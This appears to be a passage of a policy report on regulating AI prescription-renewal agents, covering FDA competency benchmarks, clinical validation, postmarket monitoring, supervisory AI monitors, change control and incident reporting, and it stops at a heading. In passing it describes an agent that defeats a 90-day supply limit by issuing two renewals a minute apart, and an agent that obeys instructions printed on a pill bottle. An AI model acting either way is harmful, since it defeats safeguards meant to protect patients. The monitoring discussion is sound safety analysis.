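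Even a very low error rate does not determine who is responsible for the remaining harm. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged Utah's medical licensing board to press for continued physician oversight and for AI use that meets established standards of medical practice. A patient injured by a doctor can complain to that board or sue, but both depend on someone having been responsible for the decision. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a journal article, reports that the maker of an autonomous retinal screening system accepts liability by contract in place of the clinician, and calls this arrangement exceptional. A state could require the same of any company whose agent prescribes without review, which would also give the company a financial reason to look for errors that its tests had missed.

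## Testing an agent's competence before release

A manufacturer that has chosen an acceptable failure rate must still show, before release, that its agent meets it. Makers of medical software usually test their product on a sample of cases that resembles future use, as the maker of the retinal screening software did. The FDA doubts that this method will work for generative devices. In a discussion paper, it considers examining such devices somewhat as medical boards examine doctors.

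### Why a representative sample is not enough

Eglovitch quotes the agency's view that methods developed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative devices. The number of possible conversations grows quickly with each question. If the hypothetical renewal agent asks ten questions and each has five kinds of answer, the conversation can take nearly 10 million paths (5¹⁰), before counting differences in wording or patient records.

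A random sample of renewals could put a limit on the error rate however many conversations were possible, just as pollsters estimate a whole country's views from a thousand people. But nobody can draw that sample before release, because there is no real use yet. The company has to rely on old records, actors and scenarios it invents. Patients may also behave differently once they learn which answers get them a renewal.

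Testing is also harder because an agent's output can vary between runs of the same conversation. If the agent wrongly renews apixaban in one of every ten runs on average, a single run has a 90% chance of showing no error, and ten runs still have a 35% chance of showing none. Many questions have no single correct answer, so someone with clinical knowledge has to judge each response, which makes large samples expensive.

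### The ten benchmark elements

The FDA's alternative starts with benchmarking, which tests the finished device outside the clinic. Clinical confirmation then checks how the device performs with real patients or under realistic conditions. How much of each a device needs would depend on its autonomy and the harm an error could cause.

According to Wilson Sonsini, the agency uses "benchmarks" mainly to mean published, reusable tests and datasets that measure performance at one point in time, although manufacturers could also write tests for their own device. Innolitics lists ten elements that the tests might cover. The last column of the table adds an invented test for the renewal agent.

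| Group | Element | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger and escalating | A patient mentions black stools late in a long answer |
| Safety | Staying within scope | A patient pleads for sleeping pills, then tries to trick the agent |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty and deferring to clinicians | The record and the patient disagree about the current dose |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | A patient on apixaban has started taking ibuprofen |
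| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | A patient reports "a bit of dizziness" and says no more |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculations and measurements | The record gives an adult's weight as 7 kg |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | The agent has to explain a refusal to someone who reads poorly |
| Generalizability | Robustness and reproducibility | The same patient lists the same medicines in a different order |
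| Generalizability | Performance in subgroups | Patients describe bleeding in different dialects |
| Agentic conduct | Agentic competencies | The patient record fails to load halfway through a request |

The first three groups are a baseline for all generative devices, and the fourth applies only to agents. A manufacturer would choose the relevant elements based on its device's intended use and risk.

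The communication element also covers automation bias, so a confident, fluent summary could fail if it discouraged the clinician from checking the record.

Each of the ten elements needs its own minimum score, because averaging the results could hide a low score on one of them. An agent that scored 100% on nine elements and 50% on recognising danger would average 95%.

### Testing what an agent does

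Innolitics summarises the agentic element as planning inside a "safety envelope", recognising tool errors, and human checkpoints before irreversible actions.

Testers can examine planning by giving the agent a goal that it cannot reach within its limits. The renewal agent may supply up to 90 days of tablets, so it should refer a patient who is going abroad for six months to the clinic. An agent that sent two 90-day renewals a minute apart would obey the limit on each renewal but defeat the limit's purpose. Testers need a log of every step as well as the final decision, because an agent can reach the right decision after skipping the kidney test.

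Tool errors are dangerous when the agent can mistake them for valid results. If the clinic's record system times out and returns an empty medication list, the agent may conclude that the patient takes no other medicines. Testers could deliberately make a copy of the record system return a blank list, last year's blood tests or the file of another patient with the same name, then count how often the agent notices the error.

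With checkpoints, the harder problem is deciding which actions count as irreversible. A clinic can cancel a renewal until the pharmacy dispenses it, but it can't undo a brain bleed caused by the drug. If every prescription counted as irreversible, a person would have to approve each one and no fully autonomous prescriber could pass, even though the FDA's risk chart includes one. A more workable approach would be for the manufacturer to name in advance the actions that need approval, such as any apixaban renewal for a patient with a new symptom. Testers could then check that the agent always waits for approval. This check would matter less if the prescribing system itself rejected such renewals without a clinician's approval.

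The FDA is still asking how autonomy, tool use, human oversight and chains of related actions should affect the acceptance criteria, according to Hall Render. For a chain of actions, the criteria should apply to the whole task, because small error rates at each step add up.

### Marking open-ended answers

Under the FDA's approach, the manufacturer would choose the expert markers and set the scope of testing, the scoring rubrics and the pass marks beforehand. The markers would be independent of the manufacturer and the foundation model's developer. Vaidya reported that provider groups argued developers are best equipped to evaluate these devices. That is a good reason for developers to run the tests, but a weaker one for letting them mark the results.

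A language model could also do the marking. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells this kind of test system, quotes the FDA as saying its expectations of independence "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". Innolitics suggests that people mark perhaps 1,000 reports and use them to train a model that marks the rest. In earlier slides, FDA staff treated the reliability of such marking as an open research question, asking whether a model's evaluation of AI-written radiology text is "non-inferior to the radiologist's evaluation".

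A model that agrees with experts 95% of the time cannot measure a very low error rate by itself. Suppose the renewal agent makes 10 wrong decisions in 10,000 test conversations. A marking model that is right 95% of the time, on good and bad decisions alike, would flag nine or ten of the wrong decisions along with about 500 sound ones. Its raw count would overstate the error rate about fiftyfold. But clinicians could find most of the real errors by reading only the 510 or so flagged conversations. This won't work if the marking model misses the same things as the agent, so clinicians should also read a random sample of the conversations it passed.

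### Five forms of clinical confirmation

Innolitics lists five forms of clinical confirmation in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure. The FDA does not suggest that every device needs the most demanding one. Lenz considers the methods reasonable and notes that they have been used for other types of device.

**Retrospective evaluation** runs the agent on real data from past patients, with synthetic cases where real data is scarce. The company could replay 50,000 old renewal requests at little cost and no risk to anyone. But the records contain answers only to questions that were asked at the time, so if the agent asks about black stools and nobody asked the patient then, it gets no answer. The records also cannot show what would have happened if the agent had refused a renewal that the doctor approved.

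**Shadow deployment** runs the agent on live cases without letting its output affect patient care. It exposes the agent to missing results, slow systems and duplicate records, which researchers often remove from datasets. The agent cannot act, though, and if it also cannot speak to the patient, evaluators can only guess how the conversation would have gone after its first question. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), asked the FDA for examples of when shadow evidence is reliable enough to support a review. For the renewal agent, it could be enough for tasks that use only the record, such as spotting an overdue kidney test, but it would not be enough for the interview.

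**Standardised patients** are actors who play scripted cases, as they do in medical school examinations. Google used them to test AMIE. The agent can complete the whole task in a copy of the prescribing system, so testers can see what it does after each answer. An actor can mention black stools in passing while complaining about her knee. But the method is slow, and its cases come from people who already know what the dangers are. An actor following a script may also be more patient and consistent than somebody who wants a prescription renewed before the pharmacy closes.

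In **clinician adjudication**, clinicians judge how the device handled real cases, sometimes without knowing whether a person or a machine made the decision. Real cases include problems that people who write test scripts didn't think of. But clinicians can judge only what the log contains, and they sometimes disagree, as Doctronic's reviewing physicians did. They also assess the decision itself, which gives little information about what happened to the patient afterwards.

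**A prospective study** follows patients while the device is in use. If it is a randomised trial, it also compares them with patients who receive other care. It is the only one of the five that can show the consequences of an agent's actions. For example, patients may stop seeing their doctor because renewals have become so easy, or clinicians may stop checking. Even a trial as large as the one at Penda Health can miss rare harms, and the supplier may replace the model before a long study finishes.

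This order makes more sense for software that gives advice than for an agent that acts. Adjudication ranks above standardised patients, but ordinary renewals seldom involve a bleeding patient, and testers can include one in every scripted case. The renewal agent would need to be tested on many old records and with actors presenting the most dangerous situations, and then on real renewals with a clinician approving each one.

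### Treating agents like clinicians

The competency approach draws on proposals to regulate clinical AI as states regulate doctors. According to Innolitics, the FDA cites three papers: Freyer and colleagues in Nature Medicine (2025), a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in JAMA (2026), and Patel and Blumenthal in JAMA Health Forum (2026). Eglovitch quotes the agency's summary of two such papers, which found generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for the present device rules. The two papers proposed regulation modelled on medical training, with licensing examinations, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

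Freyer and colleagues, writing specifically about agents, suggest that in the longer term an agent should gain autonomy in stages, as a junior doctor does, by performing safely under supervision. The renewal agent might first pass an examination, then work with a clinician approving every decision, then renew amlodipine on its own, and only much later apixaban. Utah's staged pilots already resemble the supervised part of this path.

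The best argument for the analogy is that medicine faced the same testing problem long ago. A doctor can meet an unlimited range of patients, and nobody can inspect a doctor's reasoning directly. Medical boards test a small sample of knowledge and skill, and hospitals then watch new doctors at work. This process is imperfect, but society relies on it for decisions far more dangerous than renewing a blood pressure prescription.

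That trust rests partly on the fact that human abilities tend to occur together. Someone who can work out a drug dose for a patient with failing kidneys can almost certainly read a date, notice that two records belong to different people and remember what the patient said five minutes ago. An examination can leave those abilities out because nearly everyone who passes has them. Language models have a less predictable mix of strengths and weaknesses. Digital Health Insights notes that an early version of ChatGPT reached a passing score on the US medical licensing examination in 2023, and few people would have let it prescribe. In the NOHARM benchmark, Wu and colleagues found that models' scores for safe advice were only moderately correlated with their scores on medical knowledge tests.

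Agents also fail in ways that no medical examination tests. For example, an agent might obey an instruction written on a pill bottle, which a doctor would not do. The FDA's elements on scope and tool errors cover such failures, so its list suits agents better than a medical board's examination would, but it can include only the kinds of failure already discovered.

Wrongly approving an agent can do more harm than wrongly licensing a doctor, because the agent is copied and the same fault may reach everyone who uses it, not just one doctor's patients. But copying also allows more thorough testing. In a day, an agent can work through 10,000 different cases and repeat one case 50 times with slightly different wording, which no student could do. Regulators should therefore require far more test evidence for an agent than for a medical graduate.

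During supervised practice, a junior doctor who misses a bleed and hears about it from the supervisor will probably ask the next patient about bleeding, but a deployed agent usually learns nothing from a correction until the company changes its instructions or model. The changed agent is partly a new candidate, so its earlier results may no longer apply. The foundation model's supplier can cause the same problem overnight by changing the model. A supervised period is therefore useful mainly for measuring one version, and a company should not count 1,000 approved renewals as experience for a later version.

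These objections apply less to the staged path than to the examination. Limiting an agent to a few patients and a few drugs at first reduces the harm from unknown faults, whether or not the agent resembles a doctor. A high examination score is much weaker evidence that the agent can do things the examination didn't test.

Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that lawyers doubt the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties and worry about confusion between regulators. Calling the test an assessment of competence makes the overlap between regulators more visible, since judging practitioners' competence has been the states' job.

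### Objections to the benchmarks

The Chamber of Commerce objects to claims of generalised "competency". It wants manufacturers to test, under defined conditions, how well the software performs specific tasks such as gathering information, identifying suitable treatments, recognising when to escalate and responding to new information. Manufacturers would then report where the system is reliable, where it isn't and what uncertainty remains. The Chamber thinks this would avoid implying that the software has humanlike competence.

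The FDA's approach is closer to this than the objection suggests, because it would test the finished device for its intended use. The wording still matters, because a company could advertise an agent that passed ten tests on renewing three drugs as "clinically competent", and patients might trust it with questions about chest pain. The Chamber's report of strengths and weaknesses would be more useful to a clinic than a single pass. It would also work better for a narrow agent than for a general medical assistant, whose list of tasks has no obvious end.

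The tests themselves also have weaknesses. Garcia, Sidulova and Badano (2025), who all work at the FDA's device centre, discuss the limits of quantitative benchmarks in *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare*, and describe such benchmarks as a prevalent way to evaluate generative models. According to Innolitics, the discussion paper itself names contamination, saturation and lack of representativeness as problems with public benchmarks.

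Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, are in the model's training data, so that the score partly measures memory. Innolitics favours a shared examination for all manufacturers because reviewers could compare scores across products. Such an examination would be especially exposed to contamination, since every company would have a reason to train for it. The FDA asks whether qualified third parties could keep test sets secret. That would help, but the questions could still leak during testing, because many agents send each conversation to a foundation model on the supplier's servers. Examiners would need a contract that bars the supplier from keeping the questions, and a steady supply of new cases.

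Saturation means that nearly every model scores close to the maximum, so the test no longer separates good models from better ones. This is a serious flaw in a ranking but less so in a licensing test, which only has to separate safe agents from unsafe ones. A driving test is still useful even though most qualified drivers could pass it again. But a saturated benchmark can hide dangerous failures if most of its cases are easy. If 990 of 1,000 questions are easy and ten describe a hidden bleed, an agent can score 99% and fail all ten.

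A benchmark may leave out people or conditions that the agent will meet. Synthetic patients could fill some gaps, and the FDA asks how manufacturers should account for differences between synthetic and real data. A company can check for such differences by running the agent on matched sets of real and synthetic conversations about the same problem. If the agent catches 98% of bleeds in the synthetic set and 85% in the real one, the company should not use the synthetic figure to estimate the agent's failure rate.

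The missing pass marks are harder to fix. Lenz regards benchmarking and clinical confirmation as essentially new names for verification and validation, the established checks that a device meets its written requirements and its users' needs. Both need requirements to check against, and Lenz thinks the FDA should arguably have addressed how to write them before it discussed risk and testing. A discussion paper covering everything from wellness chatbots to stroke treatment arguably cannot set numbers for each, so manufacturers might have to specify their own criteria before testing. That would give them an incentive to choose pass marks their agents already meet. The FDA could reduce that incentive without setting a universal number by publishing worked examples for a few common tasks, including the dangerous errors that should never appear in testing. Prescription renewal would be a sensible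 place to start, because companies are already selling it and clinicians can list most of the ways it goes wrong.

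## Monitoring and changes after release

Tests before release cover only one version of an agent and the dangers that somebody thought to include. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it could accept less certainty before sale if the manufacturer monitored the device more closely afterwards. Innolitics considers this the most important idea in the paper and quotes the agency as weighing "greater premarket uncertainty" against "greater reliance on postmarket monitoring".

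### The case for releasing earlier

Some failures appear only once a device is in use. Even a well-run trial of 2,000 people will probably miss a danger that affects one patient in 50,000. When the FDA asked in 2025 how to measure AI devices in practice, it acknowledged that the usual tests give a basic understanding of a device but don't predict well how it will behave in changing clinical settings, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*.

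A premarket study also goes out of date. Innolitics describes it as a snapshot of one model version and one test population, taken months before launch. It adds that the cost of premarket evidence can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Innolitics earns its income from device companies, but its point about outdated evidence holds regardless.

The risk to patients depends on how uncertain the agency is about the error rate at release. As calculated earlier, after 3,000 renewals without an error, the true rate could plausibly still be as high as 1 in 1,000, while after 30,000 it could be as high as 1 in 10,000. Suppose the company releases the hypothetical renewal agent after 3,000 renewals and gets the other 27,000 from ordinary use. About 27 dangerous renewals would reach patients at the higher rate, and about three at the lower. If clinicians had to approve each of those 27,000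 renewals, they could stop some of the errors while the company kept its product on sale. Utah's pilots work roughly this way, though with far fewer cases.

### Who carries the risk

One objection to relying on monitoring after release is that patients become the test group without the consent procedures of a clinical trial. The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026), which concerns radiology software, argues that too many patients could be harmed before routine testing revealed a problem. The think tank also doubts that the FDA would learn of problems promptly, because much adverse event reporting is voluntary and good studies of devices in use are scarce.

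The agency also has less leverage after release. Before sale, it can withhold permission until the evidence improves. Afterwards, it has to find the problem and act on it, while the company has revenue to protect. The FDA can order a recall if a device would probably cause serious harm or death, but companies carry out most recalls voluntarily. Although software is easy to switch off in principle, a clinic that has reassigned the staff who used to handle renewals may have nobody to take over 200 requests a day.

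The FDA already has some of the legal authority that Lenz thinks its postmarket ideas may require. It can order surveillance of a Class II or III device whose failure would probably have serious health consequences, and it can attach conditions when it approves a device. For Class III devices, the statute requires the agency to consider whether postmarket controls could reduce the effectiveness data it needs. That provision does not mention safety, whereas the discussion paper contemplates uncertainty about the whole balance of benefit and risk. Lenz points out that FDA guidance has long allowed a similar trade for effectiveness questions, but that the device centre has been reluctant to make it.

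Comments on the 2025 request suggest that lighter review and stronger monitoring have different supporters. Patients wanted stronger reporting after sale, while device companies opposed universal monitoring requirements, MedTech Dive reported. Industry groups argued that the FDA could rely on its existing quality system rules, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. But Lenz notes that those rules call for new verification when a manufacturer changes the design, and a generative device can get worse without any deliberate change. If companies want lighter review in exchange for monitoring, the monitoring has to be an enforceable condition of sale.

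Some questions are more suitable than others to leave until after release. The company can learn only from real use whether patients on amlodipine stop seeing their doctor once renewals are easy, and that harm would build up slowly enough for someone to intervene. But it can use test conversations before release to check whether the agent notices a bleeding patient on apixaban, so it has little reason to wait until real patients are involved.

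### Two proposals to replace review with monitoring

The FDA rejected a more radical version of this trade four months before it published the discussion paper. In October 2025 the radiology software company Harrison.ai petitioned the agency to exempt several types of AI from 510(k) review, including software that detects or helps diagnose disease on scans or moves urgent scans up the queue. A manufacturer that already held a clearance for the relevant type of device could have released new products without another application. In return, it would have had to monitor them, train users and tell them more about the software. The American College of Radiology (ACR) lists a further condition, limits on which sites could receive a product.

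Harrison.ai argued in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that American patients wait for tools already in routine use elsewhere. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products as well as small improvements to old ones.

The agency denied the petition on 1 April 2026. Its letter, as reported by Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, gave several reasons:

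- An earlier clearance does not show that a manufacturer can develop the next device properly.
- Manufacturers would have judged for themselves whether their monitoring plans matched the risk, and the FDA would have had no way to evaluate each plan.
- Radiologists cannot reliably spot the software's mistakes. When it marks a suspicious area on a mammogram, only a biopsy may show whether it was right.

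Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency cited the limitations of postmarket monitoring. The FDA also concluded that it could not legally grant the exemption, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

According to the letter, over several years the FDA put every application for one type of detection software on hold, each time partly because of problems with performance testing or results. The agency took this as evidence that experienced companies still make mistakes that reviewers catch, while Harrison.ai took it as evidence that the requirements are badly designed. The figure alone can't settle the disagreement because it doesn't show how many of the problems would have affected patients.

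The petition would have abolished review for the products it covered, while the discussion paper considers a review that tolerates more uncertainty. The refusal of the petition therefore doesn't rule out the discussion paper's milder trade. But the third reason for the refusal also applies to the renewal agent, because a clinic may have no sign that a renewal was wrong until the patient is in hospital.

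The Cato Institute's *AI and Health Care* proposes that the FDA decline to enforce device requirements for general chatbots that people use for medical questions, provided the developer discloses how its product works, sends regular performance updates and reports adverse events. Cato, a libertarian think tank, argues that developers now avoid improving their chatbots for medical use because doing so could show that they intend to sell a device and expose them to millions of dollars in compliance costs. It cites as a precedent symptom checkers, which suggest possible diagnoses and which the FDA mostly leaves alone.

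This would produce more information than the present arrangement, in which makers of general chatbots report almost nothing, but it is a poor fit for an agent that prescribes. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) explains that the FDA does not expect devices under enforcement discretion to undergo premarket review or even register. Without a review, the agency would have no tested baseline for judging later performance. The Cato Institute itself would prefer formal rules, which a new administration could not reverse so easily.

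### Three ways to monitor an agent

According to Innolitics, the discussion paper considers three methods: repeating the premarket benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real cases, and looking for drift, which is a gradual or sudden change in a device's inputs or performance. Each would catch different problems in the renewal agent.

| Method | Problem it could catch | Problem it could miss |
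|---|---|---|
| Repeat benchmarking | An update makes the agent overlook black stools | A danger that is not in the test cases |
| Clinicians' review of samples | The agent accepts "I think so" when it asks about the current dose | Rare errors outside the sample |
| Drift detection | The clinic's system stops sending part of each medication list | A fault that has been there since release |

**Repeat benchmarking** is cheap enough to run every night. Suppose each night's test includes 300 planted conversations with a bleeding patient, and the agent normally misses 1% of them, or about three. An update that raised the miss rate to 5% would produce about 15 misses, which should be obvious. A rise to 2% would produce about six, but an unchanged agent would also miss six or more by chance on roughly one night in 12. The company would therefore need results from several nights to be confident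 that the agent had got worse. It should also replace some of the test conversations regularly to limit contamination.

**Clinicians' review** can reveal habits that no test designer foresaw, because the reviewers read what patients wrote. It works much better if the sample focuses on the cases thought most risky. If the ten dangerous renewals in the earlier example of 10,000 a month were all among 1,000 renewals of apixaban, a random sample of 1,000 would include one of them on average. Reading every apixaban renewal would take the same effort and include all ten. The company would still need a small random sample of the rest, in case it was wrong about which renewals were risky.

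**Drift detection** compares current data with past data. If the average patient's medication list shrinks from six drugs to two overnight, something has probably broken in the connection to the clinic's records. The rule check would then pass dangerous combinations because some of the drugs would be missing from its data. Repeat benchmarks would miss this fault if they ran on a copy of the record system that still had full lists. But a new clinic with younger patients could produce a similar change, so someone has to investigate each alarm. The National Center for Health Research cites medical imaging research in which it was hard to detect when performance had started to shift.

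None of these methods directly measures harm to patients. A woman who bleeds after a renewal may go to a hospital that has no connection to the clinic. A week after each apixaban renewal, the company could message the patient to ask about bleeding and hospital visits, then compare the answers with hospital or insurance records where it can get them.

The speed of monitoring matters as much as its accuracy. Suppose the agent handles a million renewals a year, a tenth of them for apixaban, and 1% of the apixaban patients have signs of bleeding, or nearly three patients a day. If a faulty update made the whole system miss half of them, a nightly test could limit the wrong renewals to one or two, while a monthly review might come after about 40.

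The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) concedes that there are few established protocols for who should monitor generative AI tools in health care, or how. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) asks for standards for what vendors should measure, when a result should trigger further evaluation, and what vendors must tell users about performance.

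### Machine supervisors

People cannot read a million conversations a year, so the FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. A supervisory agent is an AI system that monitors other agents and alerts a person, or pauses the agent, when it detects a possible problem. The renewal agent's checking model checks one renewal at a time before it goes out, while a supervisory agent would review thousands together and might detect that refusals for apixaban had fallen by half at three clinics since Tuesday.

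The agency also asks how to evaluate a supervisor. The company could plant faults in the stream of cases, for example by inserting conversations in which the agent ignores bleeding or by simulating the loss of medication lists. It could then measure how many faults the supervisor finds, how long it takes to find them and how many false alarms it raises. Detection time needs its own limit, because a supervisor that finds every fault could still be useless if it takes a month.

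Innolitics has proposed using a second model to check the agent, with engineers and radiologists auditing the result against an acceptance rate above 95%. Human audits are essential because both models may miss the same errors. The supervising model also needs its own change control, because an update that altered both models could cause it to stop flagging the agent's new mistakes.

The US government is funding work on such a supervisor. In January 2026, the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a federal agency that funds high-risk medical research, announced a programme called ADVOCATE. The programme aims to develop an agent that helps care for people with heart disease and to obtain FDA authorisation for it. It also aims to develop a supervisory agent that monitors clinical agents after deployment. Combining the two makes sense because a team building a supervisor needs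 a real agent to supervise. But ADVOCATE is a multi-year research programme, so a company seeking clearance now can't rely on the programme's supervisor and would have to validate its own.

### Change control plans

A manufacturer with a 510(k) clearance needs a new one for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. It can make smaller changes after documenting why no new application is needed. It can also make changes specified in a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has already authorized.

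A plan describes the changes, the tests that each must pass and the way the manufacturer will introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The renewal agent's plan might allow the company to move to a newer version of the same foundation model on these terms:

1. The new version renews apixaban in none of 300 planted conversations with a bleeding patient.
2. It does no worse than the old version on every other test, including wrongful refusals and conversations in Spanish.
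3. It runs alongside the old version for two weeks on real requests without affecting care, and clinicians review every case in which the two disagree.
4. It then starts at one clinic in 20, and the company can restore the old version within an hour.

If the new version fails a test, the plan does not cover it. The company could fix the problem and try again, but could not lower the pass mark without going back to the FDA.

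| Change to the renewal agent | Probable route |
|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake in a message | Document it |
| Add conversations in Spanish | The plan, if it lists this change |
| Move to a newer version of the foundation model | The plan, if it lists this change; otherwise probably a new application |
| Add another blood pressure drug | The plan, if it specifies the drug and the tests |
| Start new prescriptions as well as renewals | New application |
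| Remove the clinician's approval | New application |

The hard cases are small edits with unpredictable effects. Rewording one sentence of the instructions to make the agent friendlier could also make it less likely to refuse requests. The company should therefore rerun the safety tests after any change to the instructions, before deciding on the regulatory route.

For generative devices, the FDA is considering a range of controls, from documentation in the manufacturer's quality system to authorisation before each change, according to Arnold & Porter. The agency also recommended change control plans to Harrison.ai as an alternative to its exemption. These plans help only after a device has been through review, and the company replied that they did not solve its main problem, which was the amount of evidence needed to bring a tool with many functions to market.

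### When the supplier changes the model

The manufacturer is still responsible for the finished device when a supplier updates the foundation model. The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and respond to such updates, and Covington lists contracts and technical controls among the possibilities.

A contract can require the supplier to give notice of changes and to keep a fixed version available for a set period, which is known as pinning. This gives the manufacturer time to test the replacement, but suppliers eventually retire old models. The manufacturer also needs technical checks, because Yang's experiment showed that a service can return answers from a different version than the one requested. The renewal agent could check the version named in each response and send the case to a clinician if it is not the approved one. Nightly benchmarks would help catch changes that the supplier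 had not labelled.

In the worst case, a new version fails the tests after the supplier has withdrawn the old one. The company would then have to stop the agent or have clinicians take over. It could prepare by testing a second supplier's model in advance and including the switch in its change control plan.

### Master files for foundation models

Device makers often cannot answer a reviewer's questions about a model that another company built. The FDA therefore proposes a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. The model's developer would send confidential information to the agency. With the developer's permission, device makers could then refer to it in their applications without seeing it. The agency already keeps master files for components such as plastics, whose suppliers don't want to reveal their recipes to customers.

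Innolitics says the file might contain the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care, its benchmark results for different patient groups, its guardrails, and commitments to announce updates. Applied Clinical Trials notes that a file would not authorise the model for any medical use. Each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

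For the renewal agent, the update commitments and the list of known failures would be the most useful parts. If the developer reported that its model often overlooked symptoms mentioned in the middle of long answers, reviewers could ask the company for more tests with such answers. They would learn much less about the agent's safety from the architecture.

Developers have little to gain from providing a file, and the FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose". Medical devices are probably a small part of a large developer's business, and a file could expose trade secrets or create a record of faults that the developer knew about. A promise to announce every update would also constrain how it runs its main product. Innolitics thinks that publishing such information could help a developer stand out to device makers, which is most plausible for smaller developers that need the business.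 The FDA could strengthen the incentive by requiring more testing of devices whose underlying model has no file, which would give device makers a reason to prefer suppliers that provide one. The extra tests would be justified because reviewers would know less about those devices, although they would penalise device makers for their suppliers' decisions.

### Incident reports

Regulators also rely on reports of harm. An American manufacturer must generally tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would probably do so if it happened again. The limit is five working days if the company has to act quickly to prevent substantial harm. Hospitals have reporting duties too, but doctors' offices do not, and reporting by patients and individual clinicians is voluntary.

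These reports capture AI failures poorly. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley et al., 2024) examined 429 reports about devices that use AI. It classed 108 (25%) as potentially related to the AI, and another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) reviewed reports on about 950 AI devices and concluded that the reporting system is insufficient for assessing their safety and effectiveness. Both studies covered only filed reports, so neither could count unreported failures.

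The reporting form is part of the problem because, as the American Hospital Association points out, it sorts events into malfunction, injury and death and has no fields for risks specific to AI. The association suggests adding fields for the algorithm's stability and for differences between the training data and the patients a device serves.

A better form would not help if nobody connected the injury with the software. Suppose the woman with black stools gets her renewal and arrives in an emergency department two days later. The doctors would see a known side effect of apixaban made worse by ibuprofen, and might never learn that an agent had renewed the drug after she mentioned her symptoms. Even if the company found out, it could argue that the agent had not malfunctioned, because its specification allowed a small rate of missed symptoms. Regulators could close that gap by requiring a report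 whenever a patient is seriously harmed after a renewal the agent should have refused, whatever error rate the specification allows.

European duties are stricter in several respects. Under the EU device regulation, manufacturers must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 days if it involves a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health, and two days if it seriously threatens public health. Great Britain introduced similar deadlines in June 2025. EU manufacturers must also report a significant rise in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefit and risk. A rise in wrong renewals could therefore be reportable even if pharmacists caught them before anyone was hurt.

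The EU regulation also requires every manufacturer to have a plan for actively collecting information about its device in use, and makers of Class IIa devices and above must write regular safety reports. If apixaban put the renewal agent in Class III, the company would have to update its report at least once a year, compared with every two years in Class IIa. The EU AI Act will add its own monitoring duties for high-risk systems. To avoid duplicate reports, it limits the incidents that medical device makers must report under the Act to breaches of fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination.

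Tighter reporting deadlines do not help companies recognize incidents. A European company has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, but it may never learn of a bleed that a hospital attributes to the drug alone. Utah marks AI-generated renewals on the prescription. Marking them in the patient's record as well, where the hospital can see it, would make it easier to connect the bleed to the AI's renewal.

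## Who sets the standards for deployment

A prescription renewal agent needs two approvals, even if it passes every test and is well monitored. One body must allow the sale of the software, and another must accept that software may authorise a prescription. The clinics that buy the agent then decide how to use it. American and European law both divide authority this way, and a body that holds one of these powers usually cannot exercise the others.

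| Power | Who holds it in the United States | Who holds it in Europe and Britain | What the holder can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorise a product | FDA | Notified or approved bodies; national device regulators | Keep a device off the market or remove it |
| Permit an act of medicine | State legislatures, licensing agencies and boards | National governments and professional regulators | Punish people who prescribe or dispense unlawfully |
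| Write technical standards | ISO, IEC and their American members | ISO, IEC and the European standards bodies | Nothing, unless a law or contract refers to the standard |
| Set conditions of use | Hospitals, accreditors and Medicare | Hospitals, health services and care regulators | Limit who uses the agent and how, or withhold payment |

Even if the FDA cleared the hypothetical renewal agent, a pharmacist would still need a prescription that state law recognises. A state could recognise the agent's prescriptions, but even then a hospital could keep the agent out of its clinics.

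### Authorising the product

The FDA can refuse to clear a device, order a recall or ask a court to stop its sale. By December 2026 it had issued no binding rules specific to agents, only the discussion paper and decisions on individual products such as UpDoc.

The FDA has largely stayed out of Utah's pilots. Dinsmore reports that the agency declined to comment on the Doctronic pilot because the issue was outside its regulatory purview, which fits Wen's account of its position. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the pilots do not interfere with the FDA's jurisdiction over software and devices. Neither has publicly decided whether Doctronic needs a device authorisation. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's acne agent raises the same question, because a state regulatory sandbox, which suspends some rules for a supervised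 trial, cannot waive federal law.

In the European Union, a notified body can refuse or withdraw a device certificate, and national authorities can order a dangerous device off the market. The AI Act adds fines for large companies that breach its rules on high-risk systems, of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It also has the European Commission's AI Office supervise the makers of general-purpose models. European regulators can therefore act directly against the maker of a general-purpose model, while the FDA mostly has to work through the device maker.

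Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) started a testing programme called the AI Airlock in 2024. Companies work with the regulator on problems that current rules handle badly, such as how to validate software that drafts parts of a radiology report. Taking part does not authorise a product for sale. In September 2025 the agency also set up a national commission on the regulation of AI in health care. The commission's recommendations, due in 2026, can guide new rules but are not binding.

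### Permitting an act of medicine

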